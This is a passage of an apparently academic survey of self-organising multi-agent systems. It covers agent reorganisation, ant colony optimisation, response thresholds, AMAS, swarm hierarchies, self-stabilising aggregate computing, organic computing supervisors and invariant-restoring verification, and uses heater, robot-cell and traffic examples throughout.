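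The 2012 results for agents that gradually gain or lose skills show how much depends on the setting. The figures are percentages of the upper bound, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs:

| Tasks | Agents' skills | Full method | Without extra weight on recent events | Random change | Best token method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissimilar | increasing | 94 | 89 | 76 | 59 |
| Dissimilar | decreasing | 88 | 78 | 72 | 50 |
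| Similar | increasing | 75 | 70 | 56 | 40 |
| Similar | decreasing | 79 | 68 | 47 | 32 |

The token methods are two versions of an earlier technique for rewiring networks, in which an agent that wants a new link sends a token on a random walk to find a partner. Both did worse than random change, so beating them is weak evidence that a method works well. The technique was built for networks with one kind of link and no cost for keeping links, so Kota and colleagues had to adapt it to a setting with several kinds of link and a cost for each.

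Random change is the more informative comparison, and it already reached about three quarters of the upper bound when tasks were dissimilar. Choosing relations carefully mattered most when the same few services were repeatedly in demand, and least when most agents could do most jobs, since almost any structure then works.

No real system could match the upper bound, because a real directory would need messages to keep it up to date. The method therefore probably falls less than 20% short of a practical central planner. However, neither paper tests a good fixed structure, so the results show that reasoned change works better than random change, but not how much an organisation gains by changing at all.

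The agents in these simulations also cooperate fully. Each pair shares its figures honestly and chooses what is best for the organisation. A selfish agent could exaggerate its workload to avoid becoming a subordinate, and the method has no defence against that. Kota and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs testing in real systems.

### What stops a bad change

In Kota and colleagues' model, agents can rearrange their links freely, but they must use a fixed list of relations and cannot create a loop of authority. Twenty-five agents form 300 pairs, and each pair can be acquaintances, peers, or superior and subordinate in either direction, which allows up to 4³⁰⁰ structures. An engineer could not inspect them all, but can be sure that the agents will never adopt one containing a loop, because the model rules out any change that would create one. This protection covers only what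 the designer built into the relations, so it would not, for example, keep ten heaters under 60 kW.

Hübner and colleagues give their agents more freedom, with fewer safeguards. A plan of changes may target any part of the specification, including the group that carries out reorganisations, so a plan could in principle change who is allowed to propose or select. A selector that learns from goal difference is not rewarded for keeping a rule that worsens it. That is harmless in football, but a selector rewarded for warm rooms would soon learn to favour a plan that abolished the limit on how many agents may heat.

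One remedy is to write the possible repairs in advance, so that an engineer can check each of them. In 2001, Bryan Horling, Brett Benyo and Victor Lesser built a system in which a diagnostic program detects faults and links them to prepared changes. Kota and colleagues object that this fails when the designer cannot anticipate every state of the system. Critics make the same objection to written organisations, and here it applies to their repairs. Another remedy is to let agents propose anything but test each plan against the invariant before the manager carries it out. The test must be kept where the agents cannot edit it, which is the idea behind fixed higher rules.

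### What stops endless change

Even harmless changes can do damage if they never stop. Each one uses resources, and one agent's local adjustment can affect its neighbours' performance and set off a cascade of changes, as So and Durfee describe. Suppose two overloaded agents both send their work to the same idle one. It becomes overloaded, both withdraw their work, and it is idle again. If they keep reacting to the latest load figures at the same moment, they can repeat this indefinitely, although each decision looks sensible on its own.

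Some features of Kota and colleagues' method work against this. Overloaded agents choose recruits at random, so they are less likely to all pick the same one. The penalty for changing a relation discourages changes that bring little benefit. A long history also makes agents less likely to change course, because one unusual day hardly shifts the total.

That steadiness was a disadvantage when agents were losing skills. In the table above, agents that weighed their whole history equally earned 10 or 11 points less than those that favoured recent events, because they held on to relations that had stopped being useful. A designer has to choose how quickly agents should forget, since forgetting too slowly preserves an outdated structure and forgetting too quickly may make agents react to every fluctuation.

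In the one experiment that tracked this over time, the agents settled into a steady, nonzero rate of reorganisation. The rate jumped when temporary agents joined at step 500 and returned to its earlier level by about step 700. It jumped again when they left at step 1,500, then settled faster. Kota and colleagues offer no proof that the agents must settle in other conditions. Hübner and colleagues' football team had a cruder safeguard, a timer that allowed only five reorganisations per match.

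The ten heaters would need both kinds of protection. Suppose the agents want to replace the cold-day limits with mild-day limits of two rooms at full power and eight at half. If the manager adds the half-power role first, the file briefly allows six rooms at full power and four at half, which would overload the supply. The manager has to lower the full-power limit first, wait for four rooms to switch off, and only then open the new role. The engineer must also have fitted switches that can hold a heater to 5 kW, because agents can write a new role but cannot rewire a room. A minimum time between changes, such as two hours, would keep the rooms from switching back and forth when the weather is changeable.

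## The case for order that emerges from local rules

Agents that revise a written organisation still depend on the few that carry out the revision. If Hübner and colleagues' organisation manager crashed halfway through the change to mild-day limits, the heaters would have only half of the new file and no agent would be authorised to finish it. Some designers avoid this by not writing an organisation. Each agent follows rules about what it can sense nearby, and any division of labour or flow of traffic comes from the agents' interactions.

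The usual argument for order that emerges from local rules is robustness. Hrabia, Lützenberger and Albayrak (2018), in *Towards adaptive multi-robot systems*, point out that an emergent solution has no single point of failure, and that designers can usually add, remove or replace agents without changing what the group does. Emergent systems are also easier to scale. A planner that compared every on-off combination would have to check 1,024 for ten heaters and more than a million for twenty. A robot that reacts only to its neighbours does no more computation in a swarm of a thousand than in a swarm of fifty, as long as the larger swarm is no more crowded.

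Local rules can also handle situations the designer did not anticipate. Noël and Zambonelli (2015), in *Methodological Guidelines for Engineering Self-organization and Emergence*, give the example of robots searching an unknown building for victims, each of whom needs several robots. The designer cannot know whether the robots should spread out or gather. But if robots that see a victim advertise it, and others pass the news on, they will gather where the victims are and keep exploring elsewhere. Gershenson, in *A General Methodology for Designing Self-Organizing Systems*, accepts that a central planner could in theory solve such problems, but argues that when the right answer keeps changing, the planner would take too long to compute it.

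### Trails that guide other agents

Agents can coordinate without sending messages if each leaves traces in the environment and the others respond to them. The zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé named this stigmergy in 1959, in work on how termites build. Ant trails are the best-known case. Jean-Louis Deneubourg and co-workers studied ants that had a choice of two bridges, and *Ant colony optimization* gives the formula they fitted. If *m₁* ants have used the first bridge and *m₂* the second, the next ant takes the first with probability

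p₁ = (m₁ + k)ʰ / [(m₁ + k)ʰ + (m₂ + k)ʰ],

where *k* ≈ 20 and *h* ≈ 2 fit the data well. Suppose 60 of the first 100 ants took the first bridge. The next ant takes it with probability 80²/(80² + 60²), or 64%, which is higher than the 60% so far, so the lead tends to grow. The length of the bridges does not appear in the formula, so a lead that began by chance grows in the same way.

Programmers turned this into a method for finding short routes. Stützle and Hoos (2000), in *MAX–MIN Ant System*, describe the original version, Ant System, which looks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Each "ant" is a simple program that builds a tour one city at a time. Standing at city *i*, it picks the next city *j* from those it has not visited, with probability

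pᵢⱼ = τᵢⱼᵅ ηᵢⱼᵝ / Σ τᵢₗᵅ ηᵢₗᵝ.

Here τ is the strength of the trail on a link, η is 1 divided by the link's length, and the sum runs over all the cities *l* still open to the ant. The designer chooses α and β, which set how much the trail and the distance count. Once every ant has finished, the trails change:

new τᵢⱼ = ρτᵢⱼ + the ants' deposits on that link.

The factor ρ is the share of the trail that survives evaporation. An ant whose tour had length *L* deposits 1/*L* on each link it used, so shorter tours leave stronger trails.

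In a simplified case with two routes, route A has length 1 and route B has length 2. Both trails start at 10, a tenth of each evaporates every round, and ants choose by trail strength alone (α = 1, β = 0). If ten ants split evenly in the first round, A's trail becomes 9 + 5 = 14 and B's becomes 9 + 2.5 = 11.5. Each ant then has a 55% chance of picking A in the second round and, on average, a 59% chance in the third, although no ant has compared the two routes.

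### A floor under the weaker trail

If this reinforcement makes one trail much stronger than the rest at every choice, all the ants build the same tour repeatedly and find nothing better. Stützle and Hoos prevented this by keeping the strength of each trail between a minimum, τ_min, and a maximum, τ_max. After each update, the program resets any trail outside these limits to the nearer one.

Suppose there are two routes, α is 1, distance plays no part, and trails must stay between 1 and 20. Ants then choose the weaker route with probability at least 1/(1 + 20), or about 48 times in 1,000. Without the lower limit, if no ants used the weaker route and 10% of its trail evaporated each round, its trail would fall from 1 to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, after 50 rounds. With the stronger trail at 20, ants would then choose the weaker route about 0.03% of the time, so probably none of 1,000 ants would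 try it.

Evaporation itself limits how strong a trail can become. If one ant adds 2 units to a trail each round and 10% evaporates, the trail stops growing at 20, where it loses as much as it gains. Stützle and Hoos set τ_max to an estimate of this limit. To set τ_min, they first choose how often an ant should reproduce the best tour once the trails have settled. If they choose 5% and a tour takes 100 choices, the ant must follow the strongest trail with a probability of about 97% at each choice, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. They then use the choice rule to calculate the τ_min that gives this probability.

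They tested the floor on four standard problems, with 25 runs for each setting. Only one ant deposits a trail in each round of their system, either the best of that round or the best since the start. The figures show how much longer the average tour was than the shortest possible one:

| Cities | Best of the round, with floor | Best of the round, no floor | Best since the start, with floor | Best since the start, no floor |
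|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.43% | 0.43% | 0.75% | 1.89% |
| 100 | 0.26% | 0.43% | 0.64% | 2.50% |
| 198 | 1.09% | 1.70% | 2.26% | 4.40% |
| 318 | 0.75% | 1.43% | 2.08% | 6.02% |

The floor helped most when the ants kept reinforcing a single old tour, which is when they are most likely to get stuck. But with a much higher floor, the average excess on the 51-city problem was 0.59%, slightly worse than with no floor.

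A designer can therefore put a limit into a local rule and know what it guarantees, in this case a minimum chance of trying each option. That minimum depends on the rest of the rule. If α were 2, the same limits of 1 and 20 would give the weaker route only 1/401 of the choices, about 0.25%. *Improved Lower Limits for Pheromone Trails in Ant Colony Optimization* reports that better estimates of the lower pheromone limit help avoid stagnation when α is above 1. The system is less local than a real ant colony, because something has to compare all the tours to decide which ant may leave a trail.

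### Dividing work without roles

Trails are good at steering agents towards the same choice. To spread agents over different jobs, designers can borrow another idea from insects, the response threshold. Each agent has a threshold θ for each job, and the job produces a stimulus *s* that grows while nobody does it. In the 1990s Eric Bonabeau, Guy Theraulaz and Deneubourg modelled the chance that an idle insect starts the job as

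P = s² / (s² + θ²).

Suppose two warehouse robots can clear a pile of parcels, and the stimulus is the number of parcels waiting. Robot A has a threshold of 5 and robot B a threshold of 20. With ten parcels, A starts work with probability 100/125 = 80%, and B with probability 100/500 = 20%. A therefore does most of the clearing, although nobody gave it that role. If A breaks down, the pile grows, and at 40 parcels B's probability also reaches 80%, so B takes over without anyone detecting the fault or reassigning the work.

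The biologist E. O. Wilson found in 1984 that in some ant species, large workers, which normally do little brood care, took it up when he removed most of the small workers.

The weakness is that thresholds only set probabilities. With ten parcels waiting, there is a 16% chance that neither robot starts and a 16% chance that both do. This hardly matters for parcels, because the robots will soon choose again, but it would matter for a job that needs exactly one agent at all times. A designer can specify that requirement in one line of a MOISE+ file.

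### Agents that repair uncooperative situations

A research group in Toulouse, at the computer science institute IRIT, starts from cooperation instead of from insects. Its approach is called AMAS, for adaptive multi-agent systems. The designer gives each agent an ordinary behaviour for its own job and a second behaviour that overrides the first whenever the agent notices that it is not cooperating well. Picard and Gleizes (2005), in *Cooperative Self-Organization to Design Robust and Adaptive Collectives*, list seven such situations:

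| Stage | Situation | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Incomprehension | The agent can't interpret a signal |
| | Ambiguity | It can interpret the signal in several ways |
| Deciding | Incompetence | It can't make use of what it knows |
| | Unproductiveness | It can't find anything to do |
| Acting | Concurrency | Another agent is already producing the same result |
| | Conflict | Its action would clash with another agent's |
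| | Uselessness | Its action would change nothing, or help nobody |

*ADELFE 2.0*, a guide to the group's design method, compares these situations to exceptions in ordinary programs, errors a programmer anticipates and writes code to handle.

Picard and Gleizes tried the approach on 300 simulated robots that carried boxes from one room to another. Two corridors, each 30 cells long and one cell wide, joined the rooms, so robots going opposite ways blocked each other. The basic repair rule makes a blocked robot step aside if it can. If it can't, and the other robot is heading for the opposite room, the robot further from its goal backs out. This prevents deadlock but wastes time.

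A further rule helps robots avoid head-on encounters in advance. When a robot meets another going the opposite way, it records the place and its current goal, then avoids that place when pursuing its other goal. The memory starts with a weight of 400 and loses 1 at each step, so it fades unless the robot renews it. These memories are private, so the robots, unlike ants, leave no traces for one another. Each corridor still became one-way, although the robots had no representation of corridors. The robots moved at least 30% more boxes than with the basic repair rule alone.

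A route the designers fixed by hand, out through one corridor and back through the other, did better still. Local rules have the advantage when the corridors change, because a fixed route through a closed corridor would deliver nothing. In another test the building had four corridors, and every 10,000 steps the simulation closed two at random. The robots needed about 2,000 steps to settle into new one-way traffic and never deadlocked, though closing corridors trapped some of them.

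IRIT states that it has shown that the collective does its job adequately whenever every agent acts cooperatively. The designer must then find all the ways in which an agent can fail to cooperate. ADELFE, IRIT's method for doing so, seems to require the kind of exhaustive list it is meant to avoid. *Designing Agents' Behaviors and Interactions within the Framework of ADELFE Methodology* recommends it for cases where designers cannot list every situation the system will face, yet IRIT tells designers to list exhaustively the cases in which an agent knows it is doing something wrong.

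The two demands are partly compatible, because a single entry on the list, "Another robot is blocking me", covers many traffic jams that nobody foresaw. But the list can still be incomplete. When Picard and Gleizes used a building whose corridors were only nine cells apart, the robots' remembered danger zones overlapped, so the robots could not tell which corridor to avoid, and one-way traffic never appeared. They suggest adding more situations to the list as one remedy. *S-DLCAM*, a later proposal to let agents learn their own repairs, notes that finding and correcting these situations can be hard even for the most experienced designer.

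### Swarms with a temporary chain of command

Zhu, Oguz and colleagues (2024) write in *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* that even experienced researchers often need long trial and error to get one slightly new behaviour out of a robot swarm without leaders, and that combining behaviours is also hard. Central control makes both easier. Their solution lets robots set up a hierarchy among themselves and change it as they go.

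Each robot starts as the "brain" of its own one-robot system. It carries a map of the target structure, showing which robots should connect to which and where they should stand. When two systems meet, each tries to recruit the other, and if they agree, they merge under one brain. Sensor readings pass up the hierarchy from robot to robot and instructions pass down, so the brain never has to contact every member directly. If the brain fails, the nearest robot replaces it and keeps the same goals.

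Zhu and colleagues tested this with up to 12 real robots, some flying and some on the ground, on missions such as squeezing through a narrowing passage and rescuing a lost robot, and every mission succeeded. In simulations where each of 65 robots had a two-thirds chance of failing, the remaining robots regrouped and continued in all 50 trials.

Each robot's communication load nearly levelled off once a simulated swarm had 50 members, as expected when robots follow local rules, but the time needed to form a single hierarchy rose faster than the number of robots. All trials with up to 125 robots finished in time, but about 5% of those with 125 to 220 robots and about 20% of those with 220 to 250 did not. The design also did not remove every weak point. When a real flying robot failed, some of the ground robots below it lost contact with the rest.

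This case combines self-organisation with design. The robots build and repair the hierarchy through local contact, but they build it from an explicit map, which a designer may have drawn, and designers set the goals and the range of possible behaviours beforehand. The system is therefore more like an organisation with written roles, whose members decide among themselves who fills them, than like an ant colony.

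Some hierarchies form without a map. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, trained three simulated agents by trial and error to push a box past obstacles. The agents gained reward for pushing the box and moving it closer to the target, and lost reward for collisions, but none of it depended on who led. After training, Chen and colleagues measured how much each agent's action would change if another agent's position or speed changed slightly. An agent's influence was

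Dᵢ = Σ (|∇ⱼᵢ| − |∇ᵢⱼ|),

the sensitivity of each other agent *j* to agent *i*, minus the sensitivity of *i* to *j*, added up over the others. In one run, the agent nearest the box had the most influence while the team pushed it straight ahead, another took over while they steered it between two obstacles, and the first led again on the final stretch.

The existence of a hierarchy is weak evidence here, because Chen and colleagues count any difference in influence as a hierarchy, and three agents will almost always differ. It is more informative that the lead changed with the task, and that results varied when they repeated the training from different random starting points. In one layout, a single agent led throughout in three of the six runs, while the lead changed hands in the other three. A designer who retrained the same agents for the same task could therefore get a different chain of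 command and would only find out afterwards.

### Predicting the whole from the parts

Critics of local rules object that a designer can read every rule and still not know what the agents will do together. Luo, Liao and Meyer (2021), in *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Agents' Independence in Self-organizing Multi-agent Systems*, note that developers therefore usually judge such a system by building it and seeing how it behaves. They add that methods such as ADELFE do not explain how the local rules lead to the global result.

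Luo and colleagues try to verify the rules by logic instead. In their example, two trains approach opposite ends of a tunnel that has room for only one. Each train tells the other how urgent its journey is. The more urgent train goes first, and train 1 goes first if they tie. These rules imply that both trains get through safely if both obey, but that neither can ensure this by obeying alone. In general, the time needed for such checks grows exponentially. Luo and colleagues reduce it by finding groups of agents that take no input from outside the group, and checking the system in layers. This doesn't help if every agent takes input from every other, since the only such group is then the whole system.

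Most developers rely on simulation. Mefteh, Migeon and colleagues (2013), in *Simulation Based Design for Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, write that testing is "certainly the only possible" way to validate an AMAS system. They extended ADELFE so that designers check a design for errors, simulate it, analyse the results and revise it until it works, then do the same with the finished program. Simulation finds common faults more reliably than rare ones. If a fault appears in one run out of 1,000, 100 test runs will miss it about 90% of the time.

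Design methods can make good behaviour more likely before any testing. Noël and Zambonelli recommend basing the agents on things that exist in the problem, such as robots and victims, and letting them decide only on the basis of what those things could know. Gershenson, whose case study is self-organising traffic lights, recommends looking for friction, where one agent's gain costs the others more than it is worth. He scores satisfaction from 0 to 1 and defines the friction that agent *i* causes among *n* agents as

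φᵢ = [−Δσᵢ − (n − 1)Δσ_sys] / n,

where Δσᵢ is the change in the agent's own satisfaction and Δσ_sys the change in the whole system's. If one of ten heaters makes its own room 0.2 more satisfied while the building's score falls by 0.1, its friction is (−0.2 + 0.9)/10 = 0.07. A positive score tells the designer to look for a constraint on that behaviour. Gershenson doesn't promise that this will make the system predictable, because a system that evolves also changes how its parts affect the whole.

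The best reply to the critics comes from aggregate computing, in which a programmer writes one program for a whole network and software translates it into steps for each device. Devices repeatedly read their sensors, compute a result and broadcast it to their neighbours. Viroli, Audrito and colleagues (2017) prove in *Engineering Resilient Collective Adaptive Systems by Self-Stabilisation* that a large class of these programs is self-stabilising. This means that once the inputs and the network stop changing, the devices reach a state in finite time that depends only on those inputs and the network's layout, so earlier faults have no lasting effect.

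Many sensible-looking programs fail this test. Suppose a device in each room helps find the lowest temperature in the building by repeatedly broadcasting the lowest value it has measured or received. If the true minimum is 17°C and one faulty sensor briefly reads 5°C, the devices will keep sending one another 5°C forever, even after the sensor recovers. A program that sends readings in one direction, towards a collecting device, can track the minimum when it rises as well as when it falls.

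Viroli and colleagues identify a restricted programming language in which every program self-stabilises. It includes blocks for spreading information, collecting it and keeping track of time. Programmers can combine these blocks without having to prove that each new program self-stabilises, and can swap one for a faster block that provably ends in the same state. This answers part of the objection, since the programmer can tell the final result from the program without simulating it.

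The proofs cover only that final result, not how the system behaves before it gets there. They give no useful limit on how long the system takes to reach it, so Viroli and colleagues compare speeds by simulation. If conditions never stop changing, the system may never reach the final state, and *Resiliency with Aggregate Computing* (2016) acknowledges that self-stabilisation alone then does not guarantee resilience. Other researchers have defined a stronger property, superstabilisation, which requires some condition to hold even while the system recovers from a change in the network, but Viroli and colleagues do not address it. Invariants need this stronger property, because a self-stabilising program could share out 60 kW perfectly each time demand settled and still overload the supply in between.

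### Tokens for the heaters

The ten heaters can stay within 60 kW by following a local rule for sharing tokens. Suppose there are twelve tokens worth 5 kW each, a heater may draw only as much power as its tokens cover, and rooms pass spare tokens to colder neighbours. The total cannot exceed 12 × 5 = 60 kW, wherever the tokens are. On a cold morning six rooms can hold two tokens each, and on a mild day two rooms can hold two while the other eight hold one, a combination that the MOISE+ file could allow only by changing its limits. However, a room that crashes takes its tokens out of use. If its neighbours replaced two lost tokens and the room then came back with the originals, the heaters could draw 70 kW. The limit also depends on every heater following the rule, and no agent has the job of checking that they do.

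## The case for supervised self-organisation

Some designers check the agents with a separate supervising layer that intervenes only when the agents leave set limits. The designer then has to specify the limits, but not the organisation.

Most work on this idea comes from organic computing, a field that grew out of a 2002 German workshop on the future of computer engineering. The German Research Foundation funded research in the field from 2005 to 2011, on topics from traffic control to chip design. "Organic" means that the systems, which run on ordinary hardware, should behave in lifelike ways, for example by recovering from damage. In *Developing Self-Organizing Robotic Cells using Organic Computing Principles*, Hoffmann, Nafz and colleagues explain why factories need such systems, since industrial robots usually have fixed behaviour and people often have to step in when something fails.

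Researchers in organic computing call their goal controlled self-organisation. Schmeck (2008), in *Organic Computing*, a talk on the field's basic concepts, admits that the term sounds contradictory, because engineers traditionally regard a system as either self-organised or controlled. Tomforde, Sick and Müller-Schloer (2017) argue in *Organic Computing in the Spotlight* that neither full autonomy nor zero autonomy is desirable. They also caution that organic systems do not generally outperform conventional ones. The advantage of organic systems is that they return to acceptable performance sooner after a disturbance.

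### What the observer measures

The standard design is the observer/controller architecture, which *Controlled Self-Organisation Using Learning Classifier Systems* (Richter, 2009) describes in detail. The agents do the productive work. Above them, an observer condenses their behaviour into a few numbers and passes these to a controller, which decides whether to intervene. Richter assumes that the agents would keep working without the observer and controller, though less well.

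The observer first samples attributes of the agents, such as their positions, and logs them. It cleans the data and derives further attributes, for instance speed from successive positions. It then calculates system-wide indicators and predicts how they will develop. The controller can set which attributes the observer monitors.

One of these indicators measures how far agents have fallen into a common pattern. If a share *pⱼ* of the agents has value *j* of some attribute, the entropy is

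H = Σ pⱼ log₂(1/pⱼ),

which is highest when the agents are spread evenly over the values. Richter's measure of emergence is the shortfall from that maximum:

E = H_max − H.

Suppose the observer divides the hour after 6 a.m. into five 12-minute slots and records when each of the ten heaters starts. If two start in each slot, H is log₂5, or 2.32 bits, and E is 0. If six start in the first slot and one in each of the others, H falls to 1.77 and E rises to 0.55. If all ten start in the first slot, E reaches 2.32. The observer can therefore treat a rise in E as a warning of the kind of morning peak that Lee and Zhang found in New York.

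The warning depends on what the designer chose to measure. Richter points out that the same system can look orderly on one attribute and disorderly on another. The formula also ignores how close the values are, so five starts in the first slot and five in the second give the same E as five in the first and five in the last, although the latter pattern puts less strain on the supply.

Prediction gives the controller time to act before the system reaches a limit. Richter sets two simple prediction methods as a minimum standard. The first assumes that the next value will equal the last, and the second assumes that the last change will repeat. If the heaters' total draw was 40, 45 and then 50 kW, the first predicts 50 kW and the second 55 kW. A more elaborate method is worth using only if it does better than both.

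### How the controller acts and learns

A controller can influence the agents in three ways. It can change their local rules, for instance by lowering every room's target temperature. It can change which agents interact, for example which rooms may exchange tokens. Or it can change the environment and let the agents respond, as a speed limit does in traffic. In Richter's test case, a simulated cage of chickens, the controller changes the environment by making a noise when the birds bunch together. Richter judges the controllers by how many birds die.

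The controller learns on two levels. On the first, it keeps a list of rules, each with a situation, an action and a score. It applies the rule with the best score for the current situation, waits for a fixed time, and adjusts the score according to what happened. On the second, it creates new rules and can test them in a simulation, so it can discard bad rules without trying them on the real system. This protection depends on how accurate the simulation is. Richter also warns that learning systems learn from mistakes and will make them unless the developer takes precautions.

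Schmeck distinguishes three ways to arrange the supervisor: central, distributed with an observer/controller on every agent, and multi-level, which combines the two. For *m* agents with *k* control mechanisms, Schmeck writes the degree of self-organisation as (k : m). Ten heaters under one supervisor are (1 : 10), which counts as weak self-organisation, and ten heaters with a supervisor each are (10 : 10), which counts as strong. In Organic Traffic Control, a project on traffic signals, a single junction is weakly self-organised and the street network is strongly self-organised.

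A central observer may lack the sensors, bandwidth or computing power to follow every agent closely. Richter suggests observing in less detail, watching only part of the system, or taking samples less often. Each saves effort but makes it easier to miss a violation. An observer that reads the heaters' meters once a minute could miss a 30-second overload.

### Acceptable states and recoverable ones

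To say when the supervisor should step in, Schmeck sorts the states of a system into nested spaces. The heating examples show how a designer might apply them:

| Space | Definition | Heating example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The system fully meets the user's goals | Every room in use is at its chosen temperature, and the total is within 60 kW |
| Acceptance | It meets the user's minimum standards | Rooms are up to 3°C too cold, but the total is within 60 kW |
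| Survival | Control actions can still bring it back to an acceptable state | The total is 70 kW, but the supply is still working |
| Outside all three | No control action can bring it back | The main fuse has blown |

Schmeck uses the spaces to define terms that engineers often use loosely. A system is weakly robust against a set of disturbances if they never push it from an acceptable state to an unacceptable one. It is adaptable if they may push it into an unacceptable state but control actions can bring it back, and adaptive if it comes back without outside help.

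An adaptive heating system, like a self-stabilising one, may overload the supply before it corrects itself. To keep the total within 60 kW at every moment, it has to be robust.

### Measuring autonomy

Schmeck also proposes a measure of how much control the user has handed over. Let *Vᵢ* be the logarithm of the number of configurations the agents can take, and *Vₑ* the logarithm of the number of settings open to the user. The static degree of autonomy is

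α = (Vᵢ − Vₑ) / Vᵢ.

Ten heaters that are each on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations, so *Vᵢ* is 10 bits. If the user chooses among four modes for the whole building, *Vₑ* is log₂4 = 2 bits and α is 0.8. With a separate switch for every room, *Vₑ* is 10 bits and α is 0. With no user settings, α is 1, which Schmeck considers undesirable because nobody could control the system from outside.

Having a switch is different from using it, so a second measure counts the control information that actually flows. If *vᵢ(t)* is the number of bits of internal control at time *t*, and *vₑ(t)* the number that come from the user, the dynamic degree of autonomy is

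β = ∫(vᵢ − vₑ)dt / ∫vᵢ dt.

Suppose the building has a switch for every room, and in one day the supervisor sends the heaters 200 bits of instructions while the user sends 10. Then β is 190/200 = 0.95, although α is 0. The user could take over completely but rarely needs to. This is close to Schmeck's idea of controlled self-organisation, which requires a low static degree and a high dynamic one.

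The measure shows who is in control, but not how well they perform. For example, a faulty supervisor that sent 2,000 bits of useless instructions would raise β to 0.995.

### Restoring the invariant

The architecture makes it possible to intervene, but does not prove that intervening will keep the system safe. A group at the University of Augsburg developed the Restore Invariant Approach to provide such a proof. *Formal modeling and verification of systems with self-x properties* (Güdemann, Ortmeier and Reif, 2006) presented an early version, and *Constraining self-organisation through corridors of correct behaviour* (Nafz, Seebach and colleagues, 2011) set out the general method.

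The designer writes the constraints as a formula, INV, that is true or false in any system state. The states where INV is true form a corridor of correct behaviour. While the system stays inside this corridor, the supervisor only monitors it. When a fault makes INV false, the controller puts the affected agents into a safe holding state, searches for a configuration that makes INV true again, installs it and lets the agents resume.

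A formula of this kind describes desirable configurations without listing them. It also refers only to the present state, so a program can check it at any moment. To check a condition about the future, such as "every room will eventually be warm", the observer would have to predict what the system will do.

Nafz and colleagues write the requirement on repair as

always (¬INV → eventually (INV ∨ Θ)).

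Whenever the constraints fail, the system must eventually either satisfy them again or reach Θ, a condition meaning "no solution". The designer's choice of Θ determines how strict the requirement is. If Θ is always false, every repair must succeed, which is impossible for a machine with limited spare parts. If Θ is "the algorithm found no solution", even a very poor algorithm can meet the requirement. Designers usually choose a condition between these extremes, based on whether the system still has enough working parts.

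A fault can break INV, despite the name "invariant", and the approach then restores it. Anything that must hold even during the repair has to go into a separate safety property.

### A robot cell with a broken drill

The group's main example is a production cell with three robots and two carts. Each workpiece needs a hole drilled, a screw inserted and the screw tightened, in that order. Every robot has the tools for all three jobs, but changing tools takes time, so each robot normally does one job while the carts carry workpieces between robots.

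Nafz, Steghöfer and colleagues (2013), in *Formal modeling and verification of self-\*, systems based on observer/controller-architectures*, give a simple version of INV for the cell. It has two parts:

- for every tool that a workpiece in the cell needs, some robot has that tool assigned;
- every robot's assigned tool is one that it has available.

In Güdemann and colleagues' example, the drill breaks on the only robot that is drilling:

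| | Left robot | Middle robot | Right robot | INV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | tighten | insert | drill | true |
| Drill breaks | tighten | insert | drill (broken) | false |
| After the repair | drill | insert | tighten | true |

The left and right robots swap jobs. The carts need new routes too, and workpieces have to enter and leave the cell in the opposite direction. If the robots only swapped tools, the cell could still do all three jobs, but in the wrong order.

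In this example, three robots with three tools each allow 27 assignments, of which six cover all three jobs. If the right robot's drill breaks, four of the six remain. If the left robot's drill also breaks, two remain, and if the middle robot's drill follows, none do. The cell can recover from any two tool failures, but three can stop normal production permanently. Depending on which tools have failed, it might still continue in a reduced form, for instance by drilling holes and inserting screws without tightening them.

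Güdemann and colleagues modelled the cell in a model checker, a program that examines every state a finite model can reach. They proved that workpieces never undergo the three jobs in the wrong order, and that every workpiece eventually gets all three as long as a valid assignment remains possible. They assumed that every reconfiguration ends in a sensible assignment rather than modelling a particular search algorithm, so someone still has to show that a real algorithm does this. They also left measuring the benefits of such systems to future work, so the example doesn't show how much a factory would gain.

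### Between the violation and the repair

While the controller looks for a new assignment, INV is false and the cell produces nothing. The robots stop because any that kept working could interfere with the change. In Güdemann and colleagues' model, unfinished workpieces go back to the start with a record of the jobs already done. If a robot's job has already been done on a workpiece, the robot passes it on untouched, so a drilled workpiece is not drilled again.

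Often only the affected part of a system needs to stop, although identifying that part can be difficult. Some systems cannot stop at all. One example, also from Nafz and colleagues' 2013 chapter, is the "virtual power plant", which groups small generators such as solar and biogas plants and schedules them to meet demand. If a generator produces less than forecast, the group keeps to the old schedule until the supervisor has calculated a new one, and a faster program corrects small errors in the meantime.

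The designer therefore has to choose a holding state that is safe in itself. A stopped robot cannot drill in the wrong place, but a generator that switched off during every recalculation would make the shortage worse.

### Checking the answer instead of the search

Supervisors often search for new configurations with methods such as genetic algorithms, which repeatedly combine and alter candidate solutions and keep the better ones. These methods can return invalid configurations, and ruling this out by proof may be infeasible. The Augsburg group avoids the problem with verified result checking. A short program checks each proposed configuration and passes it to the agents only if it satisfies INV. Engineers then have to prove only that this checker is correct.

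Suppose the right robot's drill has broken, and the search then proposes that the left robot insert, the middle robot tighten and the right robot drill. This covers all three jobs, but the checker blocks it because the right robot has no working drill. The checker reports which constraint failed and for which robot, and the search can use this to improve its next attempt. When the search proposes the assignment in the last row of the table, the checker accepts it.

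Checking an assignment is usually much easier than finding one. If ten robots each have ten tools to choose from, there are 10¹⁰ possible assignments, but the checker only has to confirm that every job has a robot and every robot has its tool. The safety proof covers the checker, so engineers can replace the search method, even while the system runs, without a new proof.

The checker cannot make the search succeed. If the algorithm runs forever or keeps proposing invalid assignments, which the checker blocks, the robots stay idle. Nafz and colleagues therefore claim safety, meaning that nothing bad happens, but not liveness, meaning that something good eventually does. A designer who wants a guaranteed repair time has to prove it separately for the chosen algorithm.

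### What the proof covers

The 2013 chapter splits the proof into two parts, one for the supervisor and one for the agents. Each part gives one side's guarantees, assuming that the other side keeps its own. The supervisor guarantees that INV holds whenever it releases agents from a repair, and that it changes their configuration only while they are in the holding state. The agents guarantee that they will not change their own configuration or leave the holding state until the supervisor releases them. Both guarantee not to break the safety property, which for the cell is that workpieces get their jobs in the right order and leave only when finished.

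A general theorem, which the group proved with computer assistance, combines these promises into a system-wide guarantee that the safety property holds at all times, including during repairs. If the robots are identical, an engineer has to verify only one of them, and the result covers any finite number of robots, even if some join or leave while the cell is running.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

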